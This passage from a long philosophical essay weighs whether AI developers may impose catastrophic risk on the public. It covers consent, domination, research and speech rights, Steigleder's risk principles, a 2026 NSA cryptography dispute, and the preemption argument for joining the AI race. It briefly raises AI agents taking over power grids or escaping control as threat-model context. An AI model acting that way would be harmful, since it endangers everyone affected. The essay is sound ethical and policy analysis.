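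Releasing a new AI model can work in a similar way. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that people have kept finding new abilities in leading models for many months after release. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged in its report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources without human help, and called for more research. Public use of a model therefore gives the company safety information it lacks. Customers have at least chosen to use the model, but people who receive its emails or whose websites its agents visit have not. If those people count as research subjects, the Nuremberg Code would require their consent.

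But this covers only part of what people object to. If a company tested its system entirely in private and then launched it with a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would not have used anyone as a test subject, and the danger would be the same.

The word "merely" raises a further problem. In *On What Matters* (2011), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who regards everyone as a tool and would rob a coffee seller if it were worth the effort, but who pays for his coffee. He treats the seller merely as a means, but his act is not wrong. Parfit also thought that someone whose conduct is limited by real moral concern for another person does not treat them merely as a means, even while harming them. A developer who would cancel a launch if the tests went badly could use this defence, but it concerns the developer's character and does not make the launch any safer.

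### Could anyone agree to the gamble?

Kant also wrote that the deceived lender *cannot* agree to the way the borrower treats him. Several philosophers have developed this remark into a test of possible consent, which can apply to bystanders as well as to people who are being used. Suppose a company plans to launch a superintelligence that has a 90% chance of giving everyone centuries of healthy life and a 10% chance of killing everyone.

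Onora O'Neill, in the essay *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), holds that people must have a genuine possibility of agreeing or refusing. Deception removes it because the victim does not know what is going on, and coercion removes it because refusal makes no difference. The test does not depend on what the victim would have chosen. The gamble fails this test whatever the odds, even if the company publishes its estimate of the risk, because people who say no will face the danger anyway. On a strict reading, the test therefore gives everyone the veto that Hansson found unworkable. O'Neill softens this by applying the test to the basic principle behind an act and not to every detail, so people would not need a veto over each new product. But a policy of gambling with everyone's life is more than a detail, so the test would still apply to it.

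Christine Korsgaard's version, in *The Right to Lie* (1986), is close to O'Neill's. She imagines a lender who knows that a borrower's promise is false but gives him the money because she wants him to have it. The lender has made a gift, not a loan, so even she has not agreed to what he proposed. To assent to an action, people need to know what is happening and have some power over it. A dying patient may badly want the company to succeed, but if she has no say in the launch, she is only hoping that someone else's gamble pays off. But "some power" may be less than a veto. If people understood the risk and could stop the launch by a fair vote, which is roughly what Häggström wants, the company might pass Korsgaard's test.

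Both versions have difficulty with people who cannot be asked, such as an unconscious accident victim who needs surgery. Parfit avoided this by proposing that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not *rationally* consent if they knew the relevant facts and had the power to choose. The unconscious patient could rationally consent to the surgery, so the surgeon may operate. No taxi passenger could rationally give up nearly five months of life expectancy to save five minutes, so the driver may not jump.

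On Parfit's test, the verdict on AI depends on the odds and the alternatives. If success brings the 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's simplest model, someone with 60 years left could rationally accept the 10% risk. If she can safely wait ten years while research cuts the risk to 1%, she has no self-interested reason to accept the early launch. But Parfit also believed people can rationally accept a loss for the sake of others. A man stranded alone on a rock could rationally agree that the only lifeboat should go to five people on another rock. Similarly, she could rationally agree to an early launch to help those who would die during the wait.

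The test is therefore very permissive. Parfit asks only whether a cautious person could rationally *accept* a 10% chance of death, but she could also rationally refuse it whatever the reward. An act can pass even if most of the people it endangers reasonably reject it.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason not to confuse this with real consent, namely that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. If somebody would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned what it was worth, no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Hypothetical consent matters for the unconscious patient because nobody can ask her, but the public can be asked. Parfit himself allowed that people may have rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. If the right to life is one of these, developers need more than an argument that a rational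 person could consent.

### The power to decide for everyone

Maheshwari and Nyholm think the residents of Chandler were really objecting to the company's power over them. Their account draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as independence from other people's will. Republicans' standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The master could still interfere at any moment without answering to anyone, and republicans think this is enough to make the slave unfree. They call this condition domination.

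Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that some risk impositions dominate people in this sense. They look for unequal power, dependence that people cannot escape without great loss, and decisions that the people at risk do not control. In one case, companies moved self-driving car tests from states such as California to Arizona, where regulation was looser and no law required anyone to consult the residents. In a second case, from March 2020, contractors sent janitors to clean offices used by people infected with the coronavirus. Nobody told the janitors about the infections, although the company occupying the offices had carefully informed and protected its technical and financial staff. Workers who suspected a danger could avoid it only by risking their jobs.

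Frontier AI fits this description better than it fits the mere-means test. Developers impose a risk on the public that the public does not impose on them and cannot escape, and developers largely set its level. The complaint can apply even if developers use no one and no one dies. Good intentions do not answer it, since a careful company can still resemble the kind master.

Republicans disagree about how likely interference must be before it makes people unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit, on whose work Maheshwari and Nyholm rely, holds that an unchecked power to interfere is enough, even if its holder will probably never use it. Laborde, in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, gives probability a larger role and argues that a person's freedom can sometimes depend on what she is warranted in believing about the risk. On that view, the warnings that AI executives have signed could themselves affect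 people's freedom, because the warnings give people good reason to believe they are in danger.

Preventing domination is also a better rationale for majority voting than consent is. A vote cannot waive a dissenter's rights, but it can put the developers' power under public control. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest that people at risk should be able to take part in decisions, contest them and hold the decision-makers to account. They would amend Hansson's rule to require that a system of risk-taking be free of domination as well as advantageous to each person. Money alone would not meet this requirement, because people would still be dependent on an AI company that paid everyone a dividend but decided by itself how much danger to put them in.

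Like the right against risk, the account may rule out too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them, and drivers depend on one another's care. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination in such cases is a reason against the act, but that the act's benefits often outweigh it. They deny that the benefits Chandler's residents might eventually get from self-driving cars outweigh the domination there. But they offer no rule for deciding when benefits are large enough, and developers will say that a cure for ageing is a large enough benefit.

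The account also omits some of the people at risk. Pettit developed it for relations between adults, and it does not easily explain what is wrong with endangering a baby. Maheshwari and Nyholm mention the researcher He Jiankui, whose editing of twin girls' genes, announced in 2018, exposed them to a risk of cancer. They accept that such acts may be wrong for some other reason, such as a failure of care. The same must hold for the roughly two billion children whom AI endangers.

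Other philosophers doubt that freedom is the right idea here. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) takes up a challenge from Niko Kolodny, who sympathises with much of republicanism but disputes the role it gives to freedom from domination. Kolodny thinks the underlying complaint is about being placed below someone else in a hierarchy. *Imposing Risks* considers exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of another person's vulnerability, alongside domination. This would fit a company that takes risks with the public's lives because the public cannot charge it for those risks. A critic of AI developers could use any of these descriptions, since a handful of executives would be deciding whether billions of people live.

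All of them concern who holds the power, and none sets a limit on the risk. A world parliament that fairly debated and approved a launch with a 50% chance of extinction might dominate nobody, but it would still put everyone who voted against the launch in mortal danger without their consent.

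## The case from developers' rights to research, trade and speak

Rules that put developers' power under public control also restrict developers, who have rights too. On a broadly libertarian view, people may investigate, build and sell what they like unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. Users share this interest, since a ban on a powerful system would also take it away from patients and students. The losses from a ban are certain and immediate, whereas the catastrophe that its supporters fear may never come.

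Past scares lend this view some support. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. No such epidemic followed, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria that carried a human gene. A permanent ban would have deprived diabetics of this insulin. But the biologists did pause, and they resumed under safety rules that they relaxed as they learned more, so the episode also supports pausing.

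### Freedom of research and of enterprise

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, requires states to respect the "freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so it protects users as well as researchers. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint".

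Neither freedom is absolute. The covenant lets states set limits by law to promote the general welfare. In 2020 the UN committee that interprets it advised states to act, even without full scientific certainty, when an activity may cause unacceptable harm, such as a threat to human life. The EU Charter allows proportionate limits set by law that serve the public interest or protect other people's rights, and it bans human reproductive cloning. OpenAI and Anthropic could not use either document against the American government, because the United States signed the covenant but never ratified it, and the Charter binds only EU institutions and member states applying EU law.

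Freedom of enterprise has a weaker legal basis. Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a freedom to conduct a business, but only in accordance with EU and national law. The US Supreme Court once struck down limits on working hours in the name of freedom of contract, but since 1937 it has generally upheld economic regulation that has a rational basis. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, and few people think this violates the companies' right to trade.

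Robert Nozick gave enterprise a much stronger philosophical defence, but even he did not extend it to every risky activity. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considers a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. He thinks the people it protects owe the drivers compensation, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. He worded this principle to exclude someone who plays Russian roulette on others. Writing and selling software is also an ordinary activity, so a developer forbidden to do it might have a claim to compensation, but one forbidden only to run a 10% risk of killing everyone would look more like the roulette player.

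### Whether code, weights and AI outputs are speech

The First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, gives American developers their best legal protection. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, even by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled in his favour, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before a rehearing took place.

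In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. However, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) allowed restrictions on what code does. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but because it also made a computer do something, they applied a less demanding test than the one for laws aimed at ideas and upheld an order against posting it.

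People wrote all of these programs, but a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, come out of training, and even experts cannot read them as they read source code. Those who want to publish weights can say that researchers study and share them, much as musicians share scores. Opponents think publication is closer to shipping a machine, because anyone can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Under *Corley*, a court could accept both descriptions and still uphold a restriction on what the weights do. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would drop the rule.

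Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that no one with First Amendment rights is speaking when a chatbot answers. The developer is not speaking, because it builds a system that can express almost anything, including opinions the developer would reject, just as parents do not speak through their children. The user is not speaking either, because she is asking for an answer she does not already have. The AI has no constitutional rights. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so it has no speech right to claim in the output if none of those people is speaking.

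Salib, a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, thinks that if AI outputs were fully protected speech, safety laws would face the strictest constitutional tests. One of these tests lets the state punish calls for lawbreaking only when they are intended and likely to cause it imminently, but an effective safety rule would have to apply long before a catastrophe was imminent. Salib thinks outputs still get some protection, because people have an interest in hearing them and use them as tools for their own speech, but that lawmakers have more room to regulate.

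An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, disputes this. AI companies choose training data and adjust their models with human feedback, which the article compares to a newspaper hiring reporters and setting an editorial line. *A Free Speech Dilemma* (Mwafulirwa, 2026) argues that current chatbots are still linked to human speakers, though courts might one day find that link broken. The newspaper comparison is convincing when a company trains a model to express particular values, but less so when a model writes instructions for a weapon against its developer's wishes.

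Even if the critics are right, they establish much less than a right to build superintelligence. Someone who types a command that opens a dam's floodgates is not expressing an opinion, and an AI agent that takes over a power grid would not be either. A government could also forbid dangerous training before the model had produced anything to read.

### State laws on a right to compute

Some American legislators want to protect computing itself. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers almost anything that helps to process information, including hardware, machine learning and cryptography. Any state or local government restriction on privately owning or using these things for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies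 this as strict scrutiny, the highest standard American courts apply.

The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud and harmful deepfakes. The list omits catastrophe but is open-ended. The preamble also mentions industry leaders' concern that powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. Preventing mass death would surely qualify as a compelling interest, but the state would find it harder to show that a particular restriction was necessary while experts disagree about the danger.

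Legislators also weakened one safeguard. An earlier version of Montana's bill required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI. The final act requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which they may write after deploying the system. But the act doesn't change federal law, so Congress could still ban a dangerous system nationwide. A later Montana legislature could also repeal the act.

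Supporters elsewhere make the libertarian argument directly. ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model bills, told New Hampshire legislators that a similar bill respected individual liberty and private property. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a presumption in favour of lawful computing would reassure investors. New Hampshire's bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports similar proposals in Ohio and South Dakota. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to oversee frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

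### Steigleder's two principles

Montana's act permits computing until the government justifies a restriction. In a 2012 working paper that does not discuss AI, Steigleder starts from the opposite presumption for acts that endanger others. On this view, everyone has a right that others not expose them to relevant harm without sufficient reasons, but everyone also has a right, within certain limits, to act in ways that impose risks on others.

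To defend the first principle, Steigleder imagines a man who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, points it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so there was never any real danger, but he still should not have done it. As with the first nuclear test, whether the act was wrong depends on what people had reason to believe at the time.

Steigleder's second principle avoids the paralysis problem, because a ban on everything risky would leave everybody with too little freedom. It gives people a claim right to take permissible risks, so others must not interfere when they do. But he ranks the first principle higher because the person acting has more power than the person at risk and can choose whether to create the danger.

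Steigleder then divides risks into two kinds. *F-risks*, or risks to freedom, are generally permitted, because forbidding them would restrict people too much. Some F-risks, such as drinking coffee over a borrowed book, would cause only moderate or fully compensable harm, and normally cause none if people take care. Others could kill an individual, but the person acting can control them well enough to be sufficiently certain that they will not. His admittedly controversial example is careful driving.

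All other risks are *W-risks*, or risks to well-being, which are generally forbidden unless there is a sufficient reason to impose them. They include uncontrolled risks of serious harm and risks that appear controllable but would affect a great many people if something went wrong. Frontier AI therefore falls into this generally forbidden category if it carries a realistic possibility of catastrophe, even if its developers are confident that they can control it.

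Steigleder recognises three reasons that can justify a W-risk:

- The people at risk give informed and voluntary consent, which the public has not given to AI developers.
- In an emergency, someone may perhaps impose a small risk to save others from relatively certain harm. He excludes practices that permanently endanger some people in order to help others, so this would hardly cover a whole industry.
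- A practice may be unavoidable if people are to escape greater risks or have their rights better protected. Each person must be better off in this respect, and society must help those whom the practice harms.

Developers have most to gain from the third reason, because Steigleder uses it to justify some risks of the technologies that have given people warm homes and reliable food. But he denies that every risk within a justified practice is justified. A modern economy may need financial markets, for example, but that does not make every danger that traders create acceptable. Nor could anyone meet his condition about helping the victims after human extinction. To use this reason, developers would have to show that their particular course averts a greater danger and that nobody could avert that danger more safely.

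Steigleder is strictest about catastrophic risks, which for him include the breakdown of systems that society depends on. He thinks these risks call for special precaution, and that it may be necessary to accept countermeasures that are too forceful rather than too weak. He makes an exception for countermeasures that themselves carry a catastrophic risk. This exception might cover a ban that two nuclear powers enforced by threatening each other with war. He says little more about catastrophic risks, so his account offers policy a general direction rather than a detailed rule.

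The theory also leaves a good deal to judgement. It covers only "realistic" possibilities of harm, and someone who finds AI extinction far-fetched will deny that it is realistic. The idea of control can also be loose enough to include driving, even though more than a million people die on the world's roads each year. Still, the theory helps clarify the disagreement by ruling out one defence. A developer cannot justify the gamble just by citing a right to take risks, because that right does not cover a realistic danger to everyone.

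### Two burdens of proof

None of the three liberties plausibly includes a right to kill bystanders. A scientist may not test a poison on strangers, and a manufacturer may not sell a car that it knows is likely to explode. The libertarian defence of enterprise makes this especially clear, because it rests on people's rights over their own lives and property, and the people whom AI endangers have those rights too.

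Libertarians can reply that the danger is disputed, and that governments have often exaggerated dangers to silence or control people. This is a good reason to make a government prove its case before it uses force, but developers still have their own burden of justifying the risk. Courts are wary of censorship partly because the state is more powerful than the speaker. Steigleder is wary of risk-taking for a similar reason, since the person acting is more powerful than the person exposed to the risk. If the evidence is poor, both the government and the developers can fail to meet their burdens, and developers may then be legally free to do something they cannot justify to the public.

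How far these liberties protect developers also depends on what the developers are doing. Thinking about how to build a superintelligence endangers nobody, and a state that punished it would have to police people's thoughts. Publishing an idea usually deserves nearly as much protection, since others can criticise it and must still decide whether to act on it. There are exceptions, as when a federal judge in 1979 temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge reasoned partly that people killed in a nuclear war can no longer exercise a right to publish. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

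Training a model is research, but it also creates something that can act. Freedom of inquiry does not give a biologist the right to grow smallpox in her garage, even if she never intends to release it. The argument for restricting training applies only to systems that might escape control or do great damage in the wrong hands, not to harmless ones such as chess programs. A rule that took effect only when a dangerous system was deployed could come too late.

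Companies have the weakest claim to be left alone when they deploy a system, because deployment exposes the public directly. Publishing weights has a better claim to count as speech, but it is much harder to undo. A company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

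In late 2026 the American government and leading AI companies had to decide how far to take cryptography research whose results could be dangerous. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened form of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both openly.

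Later findings were more sensitive. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and saw no immediate threat to the public. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to halt such research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

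The companies' statement did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods, but they defended the testing because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery. She argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such a stake also value public attempts to break ciphers.

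The companies defended private research but accepted limits on publication, an activity that free-speech law usually protects most strongly. Nobody in this dispute defended a right to publish everything at once. That makes sense here because an attacker could use a published method immediately, while keeping it secret gives defenders time. Both companies planned to move their own systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027.

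The government's approach is harder to defend. The UN covenant and the EU Charter both require limits on research to have a basis in law, so that people can know the rule and challenge it. VandeHei likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If a confidential request works as an order, developers cannot easily contest it and the public cannot tell whether it is too strict or too lax, though such a request may be the quickest way to deal with a dangerous discovery.

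Goldwasser's defence of testing applies poorly to building superintelligence. The researchers found weaknesses that already existed in the ciphers, whereas a company that builds an uncontrollable AI creates the danger, and people could not replace humanity as they replace a broken cipher. Her argument does support research into flaws in existing AI systems, even when that research requires powerful models. Her doubt that anyone can contain discoveries is a bigger problem for critics of AI. If it also applies to superintelligence, one company's restraint will protect the public only if others hold back too.

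## The case for building risky AI before someone more reckless does

If rivals will build risky AI regardless, one company's restraint may protect nobody. A company that fears AI can then decide to build it anyway, more carefully than the others would. This preemption argument depends on the claims that somebody will create the danger in any case and that people will be safer if the careful company leads. It can hold even if superintelligence is not worth the danger.

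### From DeepMind to Anthropic

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, they had almost no rivals to preempt. They wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Legg already thought the work was dangerous, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 gave others a reason to start a competitor.

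On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes the message among its court records. The two men and several others announced OpenAI, then a nonprofit, that December. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* quotes Greg Brockman, another founder, as hoping it would enter the field "as a neutral group". In an email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws that would require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

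OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship as well as an accident. In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make him the dictator.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead.

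Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a further reason to build powerful models, which is that safety researchers need to study them. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If such models are very dangerous, researchers will need them to prove it. The company acknowledged that it must not speed up dangerous technology in the process. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, they would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

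### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked on AI risk for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, before he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimates that AI like Anthropic's has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He believes that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

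Carlsmith also denies that the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks even a selfish person who cared only about the near future would probably do better if developers waited at least a few years and learned more about safety. The only viable justification left, in his view, is that someone else would build superintelligence instead, but he warns that people can abuse it, for example when they mainly want to be involved.

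Carlsmith expects Anthropic to do more good than harm because it can study frontier models and publish the results, set an example for the industry, and support regulation with credibility that outsiders lack. He feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he concedes that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like.

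Carlsmith treats moral constraints separately, since working for a harmful company might be impermissible even if it had good results. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows are acting rightly, including some at companies he trusts less than Anthropic, and does not try to settle the question in general. This intuition does not automatically extend to the executives who decide to train the next model, since a safety researcher may only ever reduce the danger that the executives create.

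Readers challenged Carlsmith about money, and one asked why he would accept shares that could lose much of their value if he advised Anthropic to stop. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for the time being, partly because he could donate some of the proceeds, and to reconsider later.

### Killing one person to stop someone else from killing two

In its simplest form, the preemption argument is that a careful developer may infringe people's rights because a reckless one would otherwise infringe them more seriously. Side constraints rule this out, just as they rule out killing an innocent person to stop a murderer from killing two others.

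Philosophers call such constraints agent-relative because they give each person a different aim. If everyone shared the aim of minimising killings, the bystander should kill the third person to save the two victims. Under an agent-relative constraint, she must not kill anyone herself, even to prevent more killings. One can defend this by appeal to the third person, who poses no threat and whose life is not available for saving others. The two victims have a terrible complaint against their murderer, but not against the bystander.

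The same holds for risk. A man may not play Russian roulette on one sleeping stranger to stop someone else from playing it on two others.

In 1973, the English philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that is closer to a career in AI. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought utilitarians were far too quick to conclude that George should accept. He held that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, and that George should not have to give up his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make doing so useful.

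This objection explains why George may refuse the job to protect his integrity, but it gives less reason to think he would wrong anyone by accepting. It also has little force against Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic because he is committed to making AI safe.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in 1975, also using the example of a scientist offered weapons work. Glover was sympathetic to judging acts by their results, and thought the excuse was sometimes sound but much less often than people suppose. A replacement may be less able or take longer to find, and a refusal can influence other people.

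He also attacked the idea that a contribution too small to notice does not count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers all go hungry again. An AI company with thousands of engineers could speed up a dangerous race in the same way, even if no single engineer made a noticeable difference.

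Glover was suspicious of people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean while the outcome gets worse. He judged a refusal by what it would change. Some critics of Anthropic think it would change a lot if so valuable a company shut down for fear of causing extinction, because politicians and rival companies' employees would take the danger more seriously. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, put Anthropic's valuation at $800 billion in April 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own opinion, has said that in unclear cases his decision on whether to pause would depend on whether people were likely to treat the announcement as a credible alarm or laugh and carry on.

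### When the people endangered are also the people protected

In the murderer's case, the bystander would kill one person to save two others, whereas a reckless AI developer and a careful one endanger the same people. If the careful developer's entry lowers each person's total risk of death, the developer isn't sacrificing anyone to save others.

Williams had a second case with this structure. A captain is about to shoot twenty captives, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. All the captives beg Jim to accept, and whichever man he shoots would have died anyway. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, though he denied that this was obvious.

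The next table uses invented numbers. The total risk is the chance that anyone builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone.

| Invented scenario | Chance that anyone builds it | Risk if someone does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| It enters and leads, without speeding up the race | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| It enters and speeds up the race | 95% | 18% | 17.1% |
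| It stays out and campaigns for a halt | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| It enters and builds first, but a rival builds too | 80% | 32% | 25.6% |

If the company's entry cuts the risk from 16% to 12%, everyone's chance of survival rises by four percentage points, even for people who hate AI, so it is hard to see who could complain that the company had made them less safe. This defence also easily meets Parfit's test of rational consent, since nobody has a self-interested reason to prefer the higher risk.

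In the third scenario, everybody has a complaint. Entry makes superintelligence more likely, and the careful company loses most of its advantage because it has to hurry. If the chance that anyone builds rises to 95%, the risk from building must fall from 20% to below 16/95, or about 16.8%, for entry to make people safer. A company that cut the risk only to 18% would do harm even though its system was safer than its rival's.

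In the fourth scenario, the company's founders could have campaigned against building, rather than building or simply staying out. If campaigning could have reduced the chance that anyone builds from 80% to 60%, it would have protected people just as well as building carefully. A person at risk could then reasonably ask why the founders chose the option that endangered her and made them rich.

In the last scenario, the careful company builds its AI first, but its rival still builds one too. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system kills everyone is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. Building first helps only if it reduces the risk from the rival's more dangerous project. The rival might give up or adopt the leader's safety methods, or the leader's AI might protect people from later systems. Being first doesn't guarantee any of these outcomes. The leader could also use its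 AI to force competitors to stop, but that would give it the kind of power that OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis would have.

### What the race has done to careful companies

Directly measuring how a company's entry affects the AI race would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI or Anthropic had never existed. The available evidence is about how companies have behaved under competition.

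OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suggests that a company's entry can speed up a race. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and Google opened its own chatbot to the public within four months. Anthropic had already trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began to release Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk. Anthropic therefore did not start the chatbot race, but holding Claude back did not prevent it.

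Competition has since weakened some of the promises meant to make these companies careful. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think the company broke its word.

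OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Desmarais did not find the promise to step aside for a safer project in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit. The preemption argument assumes that a careful entrant will stay careful when care becomes expensive, and these changes are a reason to doubt that, though they do not prove that OpenAI's engineers have become less careful. OpenAI's *Our principles* still provides for periods of work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before the company goes further.

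Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a lone pause could backfire because the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one company stopped to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the old commitment because of a conflict it only expected.

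There is also evidence that careful companies do some good. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass California's law on disclosing safety procedures and supporting similar laws in New York and Illinois. He also observes that other developers have come to support policies Anthropic had advocated for years. Without a frontier company's support, these laws might have been weaker or passed later.

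Yet Anthropic itself now helps set the pace of AI development. By Amodei's account, its model Claude Mythos Preview showed that the best AI systems could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure, and that AI now matters to national strategy. Rival companies and governments therefore have a strong reason to want systems as powerful.

In *Anthropic*, notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak complains that the statement does not discuss the pressures on founders, funders and staff to go faster, or how other laboratories would respond. Three years later the pressure is well documented, while the effect on other laboratories is still mostly a matter of judgement. So a developer can reasonably hope that it is in the second scenario, but it cannot show that it is not in the third. If, as Steigleder holds, whoever creates a risk has to justify it, that hope is a weak basis for endangering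 everyone.

The case for staying in the race may be better than the case for joining it was. Once several companies are close together, the departure of one might slow the others very little, even if its arrival sped them up a great deal. Carlsmith thinks a wiser, better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic's work, but it does not follow that Anthropic should shut down alone in the actual world. A company that helped to cause the race is still responsible for that, just as an arsonist who is the best firefighter in town should help to put out the fire but is still responsible for starting it.

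### An argument available to every rival

OpenAI's founders wanted to get ahead of Google because they distrusted its control of AI. Hassabis distrusted OpenAI in turn. In a January 2016 email to Musk, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. In an internal reply, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk later left OpenAI and started xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as racing each other to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests, although both believed that AI could wipe out humanity.

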